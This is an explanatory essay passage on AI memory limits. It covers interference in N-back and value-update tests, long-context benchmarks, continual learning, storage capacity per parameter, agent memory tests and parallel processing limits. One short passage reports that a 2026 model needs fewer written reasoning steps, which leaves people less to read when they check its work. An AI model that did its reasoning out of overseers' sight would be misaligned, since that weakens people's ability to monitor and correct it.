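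Gong tested 15 models from three families, with 70 million to 14 billion parameters (adjustable weights), on series of 24 letters. Gong measured sensitivity, which is zero for guessing and rises as a model gets better at telling matches from non-matches. The median fell from 2.57 at N = 1 to 0.91 at N = 4 and 0.52 at N = 6. For a model with no bias toward either answer, 2.57 would mean it detects 90% of the matches and wrongly reports a match for 10% of the non-matches. At 0.52, the figures would be about 60% and 40%. Lures hurt performance most. At N = 2, models typically reported a match for 79% of the lures next to the target position, but for only 4% of other non-matches.

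Two explanations predict these errors. One is a local form of dilution, in which neighboring positions get nearly the same score as the target, so some of the target's weight goes to them. Gong and Hantao Zhang proposed this in 2024 for very small models. The other is interference, in which attention finds the right letter but information about the other letters contaminates the decision.

To decide between them, Gong first identified the attention heads that matter most for the task by copying a head's output from one run into another with a different target letter. When a model missed a true match, these heads had usually still attended to the target. They gave it less weight than a neighbor in only 16% of misses at N = 2, 7% at N = 3 and 8% at N = 4. In about half of the misses, attention was on the target but the heads' output already pointed to the wrong answer. In about a third, their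 output pointed to the right answer but later layers lost it.

When a model falsely reports a lure, its mistake is to count a letter at the wrong distance as a match. In over 90% of these errors, a neighboring letter got more weight than the target. This looks more like dilution, but a head that searches for the current letter should find the lure, since that is where the letter is. Gong trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal activity whether the letter had appeared at the target position or at a lure. It correctly classified 95% of the falsely reported lures at N = 2 and 86% at N = 3. So the models had computed where the letter was but made little use of this in their answers.

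Gong then altered the models as they ran. Concentrating the attention of the most important heads, which should counteract dilution, raised sensitivity by a median of only 0.05. Removing half of the information that identified the competing letters raised it by 0.60, and helped in 42 of 43 combinations of model and N. Removing randomly chosen information made almost no difference. With half of the identifying information removed, the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, improved from 1.60 to 3.38 at N = 3, which is better than its unaltered score of 2.42 at N = 2. This method can't be used as a remedy because it requires knowing the target letter in advance, but the results are good evidence about the cause.

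The result resembles Oberauer's finding that people given long lists of words remember the words but lose track of where each one was in the list. Interference can therefore limit a machine even if it stores everything perfectly.

It is less clear how far this applies to the leading models. GPT-2, one of the three families tested, dates from 2019, and the newest family from 2024. All 15 models are small by current standards, and they had to answer without first working anything out in writing. The prompts were also only a few hundred tokens long, so the experiment can't rule out that dilution matters too in a million-token window. But the larger models gained more than the smaller ones when competing information was removed, so size alone did not eliminate interference.

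Models that use attention can avoid this limit. Gong also trained tiny models only on this task. Those with one layer got worse as N grew, but those with two layers and a suitable way of encoding position had a sensitivity of at least 4.5 at every N up to 6. General-purpose models apparently don't learn to do this reliably from ordinary text, though they might with suitable training.

### Values that have changed many times

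If the parties to a contract have amended the price eleven times, only the last price is valid, but it can be confused with the earlier ones because they are the same kind of information. Proactive interference is psychologists' term for old information disrupting memory for newer information. *Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) adapted psychologists' experiments on this effect for language models.

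Each model read a stream of entries that repeatedly changed the values of 46 categories, such as tools or visual art, and then had to give the last value in each. The answer was always the category's most recent entry, so there was little to search for, but accuracy still fell by roughly the same number of points each time the number of updates doubled. Medium-sized models scored 100% with three updates per category, but all except one scored 0% with 400. The largest models still did fairly well at 400. With few updates, most errors were older values from the same category. With many updates, models increasingly gave values that had never appeared.

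Length was not the main cause. In another test, the stream stayed the same length and only the number of categories to report changed. Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta, was almost perfect with two categories but scored below 5% with 46. Among open models, larger ones withstood interference better, but those with longer context windows did not. This is a good reason to be wary of calling the context window a working memory.

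Telling a model to forget the earlier values hardly helped, and its errors then clustered around the place where the instruction appeared. Wang and Sun got better results by inserting a made-up question and answer, as if an earlier task had just ended. Gemini 2.0 Flash then did as well with 150 updates as it had with 30 to 45. Removing the old entries from the context window would presumably work even better.

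Wang and Sun contrast this with experiments in which people's recall stops getting worse as outdated values accumulate, apparently because people break the old links when they learn new ones. But this difference concerns how performance declines, not how much people or models can handle. With 400 updates to each of 46 categories, the stream had 18,400 entries. A person who heard them all and then had to give the last value in each category would probably do far worse than the largest models.

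Gong's two-layer models are a counterexample, at least for one task, to Wang and Sun's suggestion that poor resistance to interference is inherent in this type of model. Wang and Sun's tests also ended in May 2025, so their evidence is old for this field. In those tests, models that reason in writing mostly did no better than their ordinary versions, but the comparison covered only four pairs of models and no more than about 100 updates. A current model that can run code could also avoid the problem by writing a few lines that overwrite the old value whenever a new one arrives.

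### Keeping a running score

Sometimes the text doesn't state the answer, and the model has to work it out from several entries. In *WMIP*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models short problems of this kind. In one, Leo and Carol each start with 15 points. Carol gives Leo 2 points, then Leo loses 2 and later another 3, so he finishes with 12. The models could see the whole list of changes but had to reply with only the final number.

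The models solved 84.9% of problems with a single change, but only 31.7% of those with three to seven. With 50 or more changes, no model got more than 10% right. When Hou and colleagues allowed longer answers and asked the models to write out their steps, accuracy on the same problems with three to seven changes rose to 88.0%.

| Model | One change (of 90) | Three to seven changes, number only (of 60) | Three to seven changes, written steps (of 60) |
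|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90 | 56 | 60 |
| GPT-4.1 | 90 | 49 | 60 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90 | 39 | 60 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90 | 31 | 60 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 87 | 11 | 57 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90 | 0 | 60 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored zero because the 16-token limit cut off all of its answers. With a higher limit and the same instruction, it reached the right number every time. The 31.7% average is partly a result of cut-off answers like these, but they don't explain the whole gap. Llama 3.3 70B hit the limit on only one answer and still got just 31 of 60 right.

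Twelve of the 18 models, including some small enough to run on a laptop, solved all 60 problems once they could write out their steps. All the information was in view throughout, so forgetting can't explain why they did worse without writing. Writing helps because it gives a model somewhere to put intermediate results, as paper does for a person, and because every extra token brings more computation.

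These models date from 2025 or earlier, and GPT-5.2 ran with its reasoning switched off. Newer models may need to write less. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a model announcement from September 2026, reports that Astra can solve problems with fewer written steps than its predecessor, and gives this as one reason its reasoning is harder to monitor. If a model does more of its work without writing, it loses less from having to answer immediately, but people have less to read when they check its work.

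### Memory tests on which models beat people

Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) had the opposite problem in *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*. They wanted models that could stand in for forgetful students, but models remember too well. They gave ten memory tasks to 50 people and nine models, from Llama 3 8B to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The tasks included repeating digits, keeping track of who lives in which city as people move, retelling a story and finding routes on a map.

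The models were close to perfect on all ten tasks. Every model could repeat 20 digits, while people averaged 6.88. Telling the models that they were imitating people with limited memories usually made little difference. Their scores on the working-memory tasks became much closer to people's when Wang and colleagues made them answer from at most four short notes.

People had to answer after the story or map had disappeared, while the models still had it in their context. The argument for AI is about this advantage, so the comparison is a fair one of what each can do unaided. But it doesn't show that a model connects the same facts better than a person who can also see them.

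The models' success at N-back seems to conflict with Gong's results, but the experiments differed. Wang and colleagues stopped at N = 3, and Gong put four lures in each series and required an immediate choice between two symbols. The models were also mostly from different generations. Model size can't fully explain the conflicting results, because Llama 3 8B is smaller than Gong's largest model.

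The other tasks were small by machine standards. The question-answering passages had about 600 words, and the maps had at most six locations. A model can score near-perfectly on these tasks and still fail on 400 updates in 46 categories, and its scores are little evidence of how it would handle a 500-page contract.

### Long-context scores in late 2026

In the 2023 paper "Lost in the Middle", Nelson Liu and colleagues reported that language models used information at the beginning or end of a long input better than information in the middle. GPT-3.5 Turbo sometimes did worse when the document containing the answer was in the middle than when it was given no documents. The models they tested are now several generations old, and their context windows were a small fraction of the size of today's.

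Context windows of a million tokens are now common among the leading developers' models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, a specification from September 2026, gives that figure, as does Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026). *GPT-6 Astra*, a page from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, lists the same size for OpenAI's model. All three developers have since released newer models.

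OpenAI measures how well its models use a long context window with a test called MRCR. The model gets a long conversation containing several nearly identical requests, such as eight requests for a poem about the same animal, each answered with a different poem. It then has to reproduce one of the replies, such as the sixth. This tests resistance to interference as well as search, because the other seven poems are similar and the model can identify the right one only by its order in the conversation.

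| Model | 256,000 to 512,000 tokens | 512,000 to 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% | 73.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% | 96.3% |

In the longest texts, near a million tokens, scores rose from 73.8% to 96.3% in one generation. This suggests that dilution is not an unavoidable result of length. It also suggests that confusion about position, which caused many of the errors in Gong's small models, is much less of a problem in the best new ones. But the test had only eight competitors, far fewer than the 400 values per category in Wang and Sun's test, and OpenAI has not published a score for a test like theirs.

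Small models still have trouble with this test. Google DeepMind reports that its Gemma 4 models scored between 19.1% and 66.4% when the test used eight similar items and 128,000 tokens. An older Gemma 3 model scored 13.5%. Models with context windows of the same size can therefore differ widely in how well they use them.

### How far the second premise holds for text in view

The argument's second premise was that engineers can build machines without human memory limits. For text in the context window, this is true of storage and, in the best models, nearly true of lookup. The contract is shorter than the texts on which GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, so the model should correctly answer a question about the notice period on page 40 almost every time, which no lawyer could do from memory.

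The premise is weaker for noticing the conflict at all. MRCR, N-back and the test with changing values all specify what the model has to find, but a model that reaches page 410 has to connect a three-year delivery obligation with a notice clause that is worded quite differently, perhaps without a question that mentions either. Attention can connect them only if some head has learned to give the notice clause a high score at that point. The model must then work out that the two clauses conflict.

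Like a careful lawyer, a model can improve its chances by going through the contract once, writing down every clause that affects how long the agreement lasts, and then comparing the clauses on that list. The results with written steps suggest this would help a great deal. But the model would still be doing the step-by-step calculation that Bostrom contrasted with intuitive grasp, only quickly and thoroughly. None of these tests shows a model taking in hundreds of relationships at once.

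How much a model can handle at once depends on how similar the competing items are and how many it must combine before it can write something down. Gong's small models had problems with as few as two or three letters. The best current models can clearly handle much more, but nobody has measured their limit in a way that allows direct comparison with people.

Even a million-token context window eventually fills up. When this happens during long programming jobs, models have usually replaced the full text with a summary, which OpenAI notes can lose details such as why an earlier fix failed. GPT-6 Astra can instead keep notes and search its previous windows, but it then depends on stored text that is no longer all in its context.

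## Can AI systems keep what they learn?

AI systems can keep exact copies of everything they read, but they can't yet turn all of it into lasting knowledge and skill. A model's weights normally stay fixed after release. When a conversation leaves the context window, the model retains nothing from it unless other software saved a record.

*Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) compares such a model to a person with anterograde amnesia, who still has old memories but can't form new ones. The model has only what it learned in training and what is in its context window. If it works through ten thousand contracts in separate conversations, it starts the last one with no more experience than it had for the first.

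### Why further training overwrites old abilities

One solution is to keep training the model on each new contract, but this can spoil answers it already gets right. The same weights in a neural network contribute to many different answers, so changing them to correct one answer can also change others.

Suppose a tiny model predicts how many weeks a contract will take to negotiate. It has one weight for long contracts and another for foreign parties, both starting at zero, and it adds up the weights that apply. A firm first trains the model on long contracts with foreign parties, which take six weeks, and both weights rise to 3. Then the firm trains it on long contracts with domestic parties, which take five weeks. Only the first weight applies to these, so it rises to 5. The model now predicts eight weeks for a long contract with a foreign party, although those contracts still take six.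 Weights of 5 and 1 would fit both kinds, but training on domestic contracts alone leaves the second weight at 3.

Researchers call a severe loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting. Work published in 1989 showed that successive updates to shared weights could overwrite earlier knowledge, according to a short history of the field in the paper *Continual Learning Exam* (2026).

In the example, the firm could avoid the problem by training on both kinds of contract together. This also works for large models, but Behrouz and colleagues point out that retraining on all the old and new text is too expensive to do often. Engineers can also mix a sample of old examples into the new training data, penalize changes to the weights that matter most for earlier tasks, or add new weights for new material. The more weights the penalties protect, however, the fewer are free to learn anything new.

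### How much fits in the weights

Even without overwriting, a model can store only a limited amount. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured this limit in *How much do language models memorize?* by training models on random strings of bits. A model can often predict ordinary text from general knowledge, but random strings contain no patterns to learn, so it can predict one only if it has memorized it. The better the model predicts a string, the fewer bits are needed to write it down with the model's help, and the number of bits saved measures how much the model has stored.

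As Morris and colleagues added more strings, the total amount stored rose and then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Using 32 bits for each parameter instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. For a model with a trillion parameters, the estimate implies

**1 trillion × 3.6 bits = 3.6 trillion bits = 450 gigabytes**

A training set of 20 trillion tokens, at about four bytes per token, is 80 terabytes of text. The model could therefore store less than 1% of it word for word. Text is repetitive, so more of the information could fit if it were compressed. But even if software could compress the text to an eighth of its size, the model would have room for less than 5% of it.

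Other measurements give lower figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate of 2 bits per parameter by Allen-Zhu and Li, who used invented facts instead of random strings. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the random-data experiment in a different setup and got about 0.78 bits per parameter.

| Estimate | Bits per parameter | Capacity of a trillion parameters | Share of 80 terabytes |
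|---|---|---|---|
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | 0.78 | 98 gigabytes | 0.1% |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | 2 | 250 gigabytes | 0.3% |
| Morris and colleagues | 3.6 | 450 gigabytes | 0.6% |

All of these totals are extrapolations. The largest model Morris and colleagues trained had 1.5 billion parameters, and the models for which they list capacities had at most 7 million. But on every estimate, less than 1% of the text would fit in the model, so the capacity estimates would have to be more than a hundred times too low for all of it to fit.

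A model that has reached its capacity can still learn. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, the models memorized individual passages until they were full. With more text, they stored less about each passage and more about patterns that many passages share. Richards and Frankland consider this kind of forgetting useful, but a machine that does it is not an AI that forgets nothing.

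### How much a person stores

The billion-bit estimate that Bostrom cites for human memory comes from Landauer (1986), *How Much do People Remember?*, which based it on memory experiments rather than a count of brain cells. According to Merkle (1988), *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, Landauer analyzed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words and music, and took a test minutes or days later. Many of the tests were multiple-choice, so that even a vague memory would count. Researchers often compared the results with those of people who had never seen the material, to allow for guessing. Landauer divided the amount remembered by the time spent studying and got about two bits per second for every kind of material. Over a lifetime, this adds up to somewhat more than a billion bits.

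On these estimates, a trillion-parameter model can store about 3,600 times as much as a person. Merkle thinks Landauer's figure is accurate only to within a factor of ten. The figure also leaves out skills such as riding a bicycle, and it measures what people do remember, which may be far less than a brain could hold. Landauer (1988) made that distinction in the title of *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities*. The brain has roughly 10 trillion to 1,000 trillion connections between cells, and if each stored a few bits, the brain's capacity would exceed the model's.

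The model may keep no larger a share of each document than a person does. The 500-page contract is about 800 kilobytes of text. If the lawyer reads it in ten hours and retains two bits per second, she keeps 72,000 bits (9 kilobytes), or about 1% of the text. If training divided the model's 3.6 trillion bits evenly among 20 trillion tokens, a document as long as the contract would get 36,000 bits, half as much as the lawyer keeps. Training doesn't divide capacity evenly, and both figures are rough, but they suggest that the model stores more than a person because it has read so much more.

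### Why GPT-5 scored zero for storage

GPT-5 scored zero for long-term storage because of the kind of tasks Hendrycks and colleagues put in that part of their AGI test. A model can do the working-memory tasks, such as adding a number to a short list and then reversing the list, with information it has just received. The retrieval tasks, such as listing as many uses for a pencil as possible, draw on what it learned in training.

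The storage tasks test whether a model remembers details from earlier experiences, such as the plot of a film the user showed it last weekend or a balance-sheet format they discussed earlier in the week. A model with fixed weights that starts every conversation from scratch cannot remember such details, so GPT-5 scored zero on all three parts of the storage test.

Hendrycks and colleagues regard both search tools and long context windows as "capability contortions" that hide the missing ability. That seems too strict for facts, since a user who wants an address from yesterday will be satisfied if the software looks it up. The criticism is more reasonable for skills, because an agent that can look up every contract it has handled has not necessarily become better at reading them.

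Despite the zero, GPT-5 scored 57 out of 100 overall. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that a simple average lets strength in mathematics make up for having no lasting memory. He uses a more general formula:

**score = (average of s^p)^(1/p)**

Here, s stands for each of the ten scores, and p determines how much strong scores can offset weak ones. The formula gives the ordinary average at p = 1, and weak scores count for more as p falls. For example, scores of 100 and 25 average 62.5 at p = 1, but only 40 at p = −1. GPT-5's score, averaged over all values of p from −1 to 1, is 24%.

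That result depends heavily on how Fourati handles zeros. If any score is zero, the formula breaks down or gives zero for low values of p, so he replaces zeros with a tiny number. At p = 0, where the formula becomes the geometric mean, GPT-5 gets 16%. If it had scored 1% for storage instead of zero, it would have got nearly 40%.

Reynolds (2025) argues in *From Checklists to Clusters* that storage deserves special attention because other abilities build on it. Even a slow system can learn over time, unless it retains nothing and so can't build on its experience. But his illustrative weights, based largely on human intelligence tests, give storage only 7%, less than the 10% he criticizes. His proposal to retest systems after a delay seems more useful. A model has not learned a skill if it solves a type of problem today but fails at it tomorrow without access to the earlier text.

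Hendrycks and colleagues concede that other weights would be reasonable, though different weights would still leave a score of zero for storage unchanged. They also say that a system scoring 90% overall and zero for storage would still have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting all ten scores.

In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) called continual learning the most uncertain of the remaining gaps and thought that closing it would probably take a breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models. Khoja also helped write the test. In August 2026, the results page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so evidence about newer systems has to come from other tests.

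### Searchable records and notes

A searchable store of the original documents gives a model a kind of long-term memory without changing its weights. The store keeps every contract word for word, however old it is.

An agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks using software tools, can also write notes for itself. These can record lessons as well as facts, for example that one client always puts exceptions in the definitions. The agent can read a page of notes before every task, which it couldn't do with ten thousand contracts. But it loses whatever it left out of the notes unless it can go back to the original contracts.

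In most systems, the model itself also has to keep its notes up to date. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes three stages: the agent writes down facts, decides whether to add, change or delete entries, and later reads them to answer a question. In the paper's example, a model with 0.6 billion parameters replaced a fact about the user's car with an unrelated preference about hiking, an error that would not show until someone asked about the car. An 8-billion-parameter model from the same family kept the fact.

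### Tests of learning from experience

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) states that current agents can't reliably improve from experience over long periods of use. Two tests from 2026 give some idea of how much they can improve.

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on series of related problems in six fields. In one series, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The tables have cryptic names, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other products. An agent that remembers these quirks needs fewer searches to answer later questions. Halfway through, the database changes and some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

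A strong model might do well on such problems without learning anything. Asawa and colleagues therefore ran each system both with and without its past experience, and calculated

**gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)**

A system that scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it has a gain of 15/60, or 25%.

| Model and memory | Gain |
|---|---|
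| Claude Sonnet 4.6, full history in context | 25.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, notes | 18.2% |
| GPT-5.4, full history in context | 20.1% |
| GPT-5.4, searchable memories (Mem0) | 20.2% |
| GPT-5.4, notes | 7.8% |

The best system kept its whole history in the context window. Asawa and colleagues conclude that this works better than software designed to manage memories. The full history did do better than notes, but Mem0, which extracts memories automatically and retrieves the ten most relevant, did as well as the full history. Each series also had only tens of problems. An agent would build up a much longer history over years of work, and that history would not fit in any current context window.

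Agents often kept their early mistakes even after feedback showed that their answers were wrong, and a better memory is little help to an agent that has stored a wrong conclusion. Agents also sometimes performed worse with stored memories, because the memories were out of date or generalized too far from a few cases.

*Continual Learning Exam* tests agents on 120 professional tasks. Each task has five levels, and an agent must pass one level to reach the next. In one task, the agent maintains the design of a computer chip. It lists the bug fixes that affect the chip at the first level and needs that list again later. The model's weights stay fixed, but the agent can carry notes and skills from one task to the next. With feedback and a second attempt at each level, the best system, Anthropic's Claude Code running the Opus 5 model, passed 47.7% of the levels and finished 28 of the 120 tasks.

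These results are weaker evidence against memory than they appear. To pass a level, an agent had to satisfy every item on a checklist that averaged 27 items, and any level it didn't reach counted as a failure. Among the tasks in which Claude Code reached a given level, its pass rates for levels one to five were 86%, 66%, 69%, 85% and 70%. The rate did not fall steadily as the agent had more to remember, although the tasks in which it reached later levels may have been easier. The test also lacks the comparison that Asawa and colleagues made. The researchers acknowledge that to show how much the retained notes helped, they would have to run the same agents with a blank memory at the start of each task.

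The software around the model made a large difference. The same six models passed an average of 28.2% of levels with a program called Hermes-Agent and 16.8% with another, OpenClaw. Better note management may explain part of the gap, but the programs also differ in other ways.

### Google's sleep framework

Neither test included systems that change their weights as they learn. Behrouz and colleagues developed a method for doing this, and Google Research's *The sleep framework* presented it to a wider audience in October 2026. The framework's name comes from the theory that the brain moves recent memories into more permanent storage during sleep. The method divides the model's weights into groups, some that change often and others that rarely change.

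1. While the model is in use, new information changes the fast groups first.
2. Before a fast group changes again and loses what it holds, the model stops taking input and adds a small set of new weights to a slower group.
3. Training adjusts only these new weights until the enlarged model responds much as the old one did. The older weights in the slower group stay frozen, which protects earlier knowledge.
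4. The model then "dreams", which means that it writes practice texts about the new material. Training rewards it for texts that improve the performance of a copy of the model.

In one experiment, a model studied short passages and then answered questions about them without seeing the passages again. In SEAL, an earlier method, a model also writes its own practice texts.

| Method | After one passage | After 200 passages |
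|---|---|---|
| No study | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Ordinary further training | 33.4% | 32.0% |
| SEAL | 46.7% | 43.2% |
| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7% | 36.2% |
| Full sleep framework | 48.9% | 46.2% |

Ordinary training on the passages hardly helped, so showing a model some text and updating its weights isn't enough. Most of the improvement came from the practice texts, and the full framework scored only two or three points higher than SEAL. After studying 200 passages, the model still got more than half of the questions wrong. The net improvement of 14.3 points was about a fifth of what was possible.

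The method did better at preventing catastrophic forgetting. Behrouz and colleagues had models learn to translate from Manchu and Kalamang, two languages absent from their training. When the models learned the languages one after the other using only text in the context window, they lost most of what they had gained. A version with three stages of consolidation did nearly as well as when it learned each language separately. This is encouraging, but two languages are a short sequence compared with years of work, and most of the experiments used models of 1 to 8 billion parameters.

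Each period of sleep also uses up weights. Engineers can keep adding more or set some aside in advance, but either way the model needs more room as it learns. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured the capacity of an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained while the rest of the model stays fixed, and found at least 2 bits per weight in one model. At that rate, storing the uncompressed text of the contract would take about 3.2 million new weights. Stored at 16 bits each, those weights would take up eight times as much space as the text. Weights are therefore an inefficient place to keep exact wording and are better used for patterns and skills.

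### Where each remedy fails

A searchable store comes closest to forgetting nothing, because it keeps the original text even if the model never retrieves it. Its main weakness is that the system still has to search for the right thing.

*MemDoctor* (2026) examined a small system that remembers text and images, and traced each wrong answer to the stage where the error began. Retrieving memories accounted for 34% of the errors, writing them for 18% and updating them for 10%. The other 38% began only when the model composed its answer, so perfect records and search would probably not have prevented them. *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (2026) calls it a utilization failure when a system retrieves a relevant memory but still gives a wrong answer. The *MemDoctor* percentages come from one system with 4 billion parameters, and a stronger model would presumably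 make fewer mistakes at every stage.

Notes can fail earlier, when the agent writes them, because no later search of the notes can recover a detail that it left out.

Weight updates also lose most of the detail when they store information, and they are the only one of these methods that can damage what the model has already learned. But they can change how a model approaches a new problem. After training on enough contracts, a model might check notice periods against minimum terms without being told to, and so choose what to search for. By late 2026, nobody had shown that a system could keep learning this way for years without losing its earlier abilities. The argument's second premise is therefore still a prediction when applied to a machine that learns everything permanently.

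## What would unlimited parallel processing add?

Unlimited parallel processing would help greatly with problems that split into many separate parts, but very little with reasoning in which each step needs the result of the previous one. A machine that could compare all 499,500 pairs of clauses in the contract at once would find the conflict between pages 40 and 410 in the time it takes to compare two clauses. But it might have to work through definitions, exceptions and case law one after another to decide which clause a court would enforce, and extra processors would hardly shorten that work.

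### A parallel brain with one train of thought

The brain's billions of neurons work in parallel, and people can keep their balance, recognize a face and follow a conversation at the same time. Deliberate thought is harder to do in parallel, and few people can multiply 17 by 24 while composing a letter.

Psychologists find the same limit in much easier tasks. In a typical experiment, a person presses one key to show whether a tone is high or low and another to show which letter has appeared on a screen. When the letter comes very soon after the tone, the response to the letter is late, a delay psychologists call the psychological refractory period. Harold Pashler proposes that this happens because people can perceive two signals at once and make two movements at once, but can choose only one response at a time.

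Suppose a person doing each task takes 100 milliseconds to perceive the signal, 200 to choose a response and 100 to move, 400 in all. If the letter appears 50 milliseconds after the tone, the person has perceived it at 150 milliseconds but is busy choosing a response to the tone until 300. They start choosing a response to the letter 150 milliseconds late, so responding to it takes 550 milliseconds instead of 400. Shortening the gap between tone and letter by a millisecond adds a millisecond of delay, and experiments with short gaps find roughly this pattern.

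Practice can nearly remove the bottleneck for some simple tasks. In 2001 Eric Schumacher and colleagues had people press a key for the position of a circle while saying a number for the pitch of a tone. After several sessions of practice, some of them could do both with almost no delay. These were simple, fixed responses, however, and nobody has trained a person to follow two legal arguments at once.

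Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, at the California Institute of Technology, surveyed how fast people process information in typing, movement, perception and memory. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), a paper on brain-computer interfaces, gives their typical result as about 10 bits per second. A fast typist, for example, writes 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. Zheng and Meister estimate that the senses take in about a billion bits per second.

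The figure counts only information that changes the outcome of the task, such as which key someone hits but not how hard. It is therefore a poor measure of how much computation goes into an action. A chess player who thinks for ten minutes and then picks one of 30 legal moves has produced about 5 bits, though the brain has presumably done a great deal of computation to choose the move.

Sebastian Musslick and Jonathan Cohen argue that such a parallel brain does so much in sequence because its tasks share representations, meaning that the same patterns of brain activity serve several purposes. Reading the word "green" and naming the red ink it is printed in both use the same speech system, so a person who did both at once would mix up the answers. The brain avoids this by doing one task at a time. Sharing also lets what a person learns in one task carry over to others. A brain with separate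 pathways for every task could do many at once, but it would have to learn each one from scratch.

In *No Coincidence, George*, Frankland, Webb and Cohen apply a similar idea to the limits that George Miller found for memory span and for identifying tones. They attribute such limits to compositionality, which means representing many things by combining a few reusable parts. With the parts "red", "green", "square" and "circle", a mind can represent four different objects. But if all four parts are active at once, it can't tell a red square and a green circle from a green square and a red circle unless it also records which color goes with which shape. Oberauer found a similar problem with bindings in memory for word lists.

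If these accounts are right, adding processors alone would not remove the limit, because a machine that reuses its representations would also have to keep its tasks from interfering with one another. In simulations published in 2014, Cohen and other colleagues found that even modest sharing of representations severely limits how many tasks a network can do at once, and that a larger network helps surprisingly little. Unlike a brain, a machine can run a separate copy of itself for each task. This prevents interference, but the copies can't use one another's results until they communicate.

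### Breadth or speed

Sotala suggested in 2012 that extra parallel processing power would act like a larger working memory. He observed that computers were gaining more from additional processors than from faster ones, so a future AI might not be able to think much faster than a person. But he argued that general intelligence must involve at least some highly parallel algorithms, since the brain works in parallel. More processors could then let a mind follow more trains of thought at once and take more into account in each decision. He also cited correlations between brain size and intelligence in rats, in humans and across species.

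The correlation in humans is weak support. Studies that measure brain volume with scanners usually find correlations of about .2 to .4, which is 4% to 16% of shared variance. The brain is also an awkward example for Sotala. It has billions of neurons working in parallel but holds only about four chunks in working memory, so parallel hardware evidently doesn't guarantee a large working memory.

Running more copies of a machine provides only one of Sotala's two benefits, the ability to pursue more trains of thought at once. A hundred lawyers who each keep four clauses in mind hold 400 clauses between them, but none of them can see how twelve clauses interact. To take more into account in a single decision, the machine also needs a way to combine the results, which the copies alone don't provide.

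Bostrom sees the machine's advantage in serial speed. In the list that AI Impacts reprints, he notes that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a processor runs at about two billion cycles a second. Anything the brain does in under a second can therefore involve no more than about a hundred sequential operations. He thinks the brain has to rely on parallelism, and that many of the most useful algorithms are hard to parallelize. On this view, a mind would gain most by combining the brain's kind of pattern recognition with fast serial processing. Sotala also values speed, and points out that a mind running 10% faster gains more than a month every year.

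### How much faster many processors can be

The computer engineer Gene Amdahl gave the standard formula for the benefit of extra processors in 1967. If a fraction f of the work can run in parallel, then n processors finish it faster than one by a factor of

**speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)**

Suppose one lawyer needs 100 hours to review the whole contract. She spends 95 hours reading and comparing clauses, work she could divide among assistants, and five hours deciding what the results mean for her client, which she has to do herself. With 100 readers, the first part takes 0.95 hours and the second still takes five, so the review takes 5.95 hours, 16.8 times as fast as the lawyer working alone. Even with unlimited readers, the review would take five hours, which is 20 times as fast.

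| Share that can run in parallel | 10 processors | 100 processors | 1,000 processors | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 91.0 | 100 |

Once the firm has 100 readers, it would save more time by halving the five hours of judgment than by hiring a million more readers. With unlimited parallel processing, the time the work takes depends only on its serial part.

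John Gustafson replied in 1988 that people with more processors usually take on larger problems. As Sotala explains, the parallel part of a problem tends to grow with the amount of data, while the serial part stays about the same. If the review still takes 100 hours but the firm has 100 readers, they can do 9,500 hours of reading and comparing, and cover a hundred contracts instead of one. A single lawyer would need 9,505 hours for the whole review, so the speedup is 95 rather than 16.8.

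Gustafson's reply supports Sotala's claim well that a mind with more parallel power could take more into account. But it assumes that the serial part stays the same. If one partner has to spend five hours judging each of the hundred contracts, she needs 500 hours, and everyone else waits for her. The firm can hire more partners if the contracts are unrelated, but it may not be able to divide the work if she is judging how all of them together affect one merger.

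### Steps that must follow one another

Serial depth is the number of steps in a computation that must be done one after another. It can be much smaller than the total number of steps. To add up 1,024 prices, one clerk needs 1,023 additions in a row. A large enough team can add them in pairs, then add the 512 results in pairs, and so on, finishing in ten rounds.

Other problems are much harder to split into steps that can be done at the same time. Suppose a contract sets each year's price by a complicated rule that depends on the price the year before. Nobody can work out the price for year ten without the price for year nine, unless the team works out an answer in advance for every possible year-nine price. Unlimited processors would make this possible, but the number of cases can grow very quickly. If a decision depends on 20 yes-or-no questions in a row, there are 1,048,576 possible series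 of answers. Theorists believe that some long chains of steps have no practical shortcut, though they have not proved it.

Language models have the same constraint. To produce one token, a model passes information through a fixed number of layers, and each layer can use only the results of the layers below it. A model with 80 layers performs 80 rounds of attention per token, whether it is asked for the capital of France or the best move in a difficult chess position. Within each layer, the model processes all the text in parallel, so a longer context window lets it process more text in each round without adding rounds.

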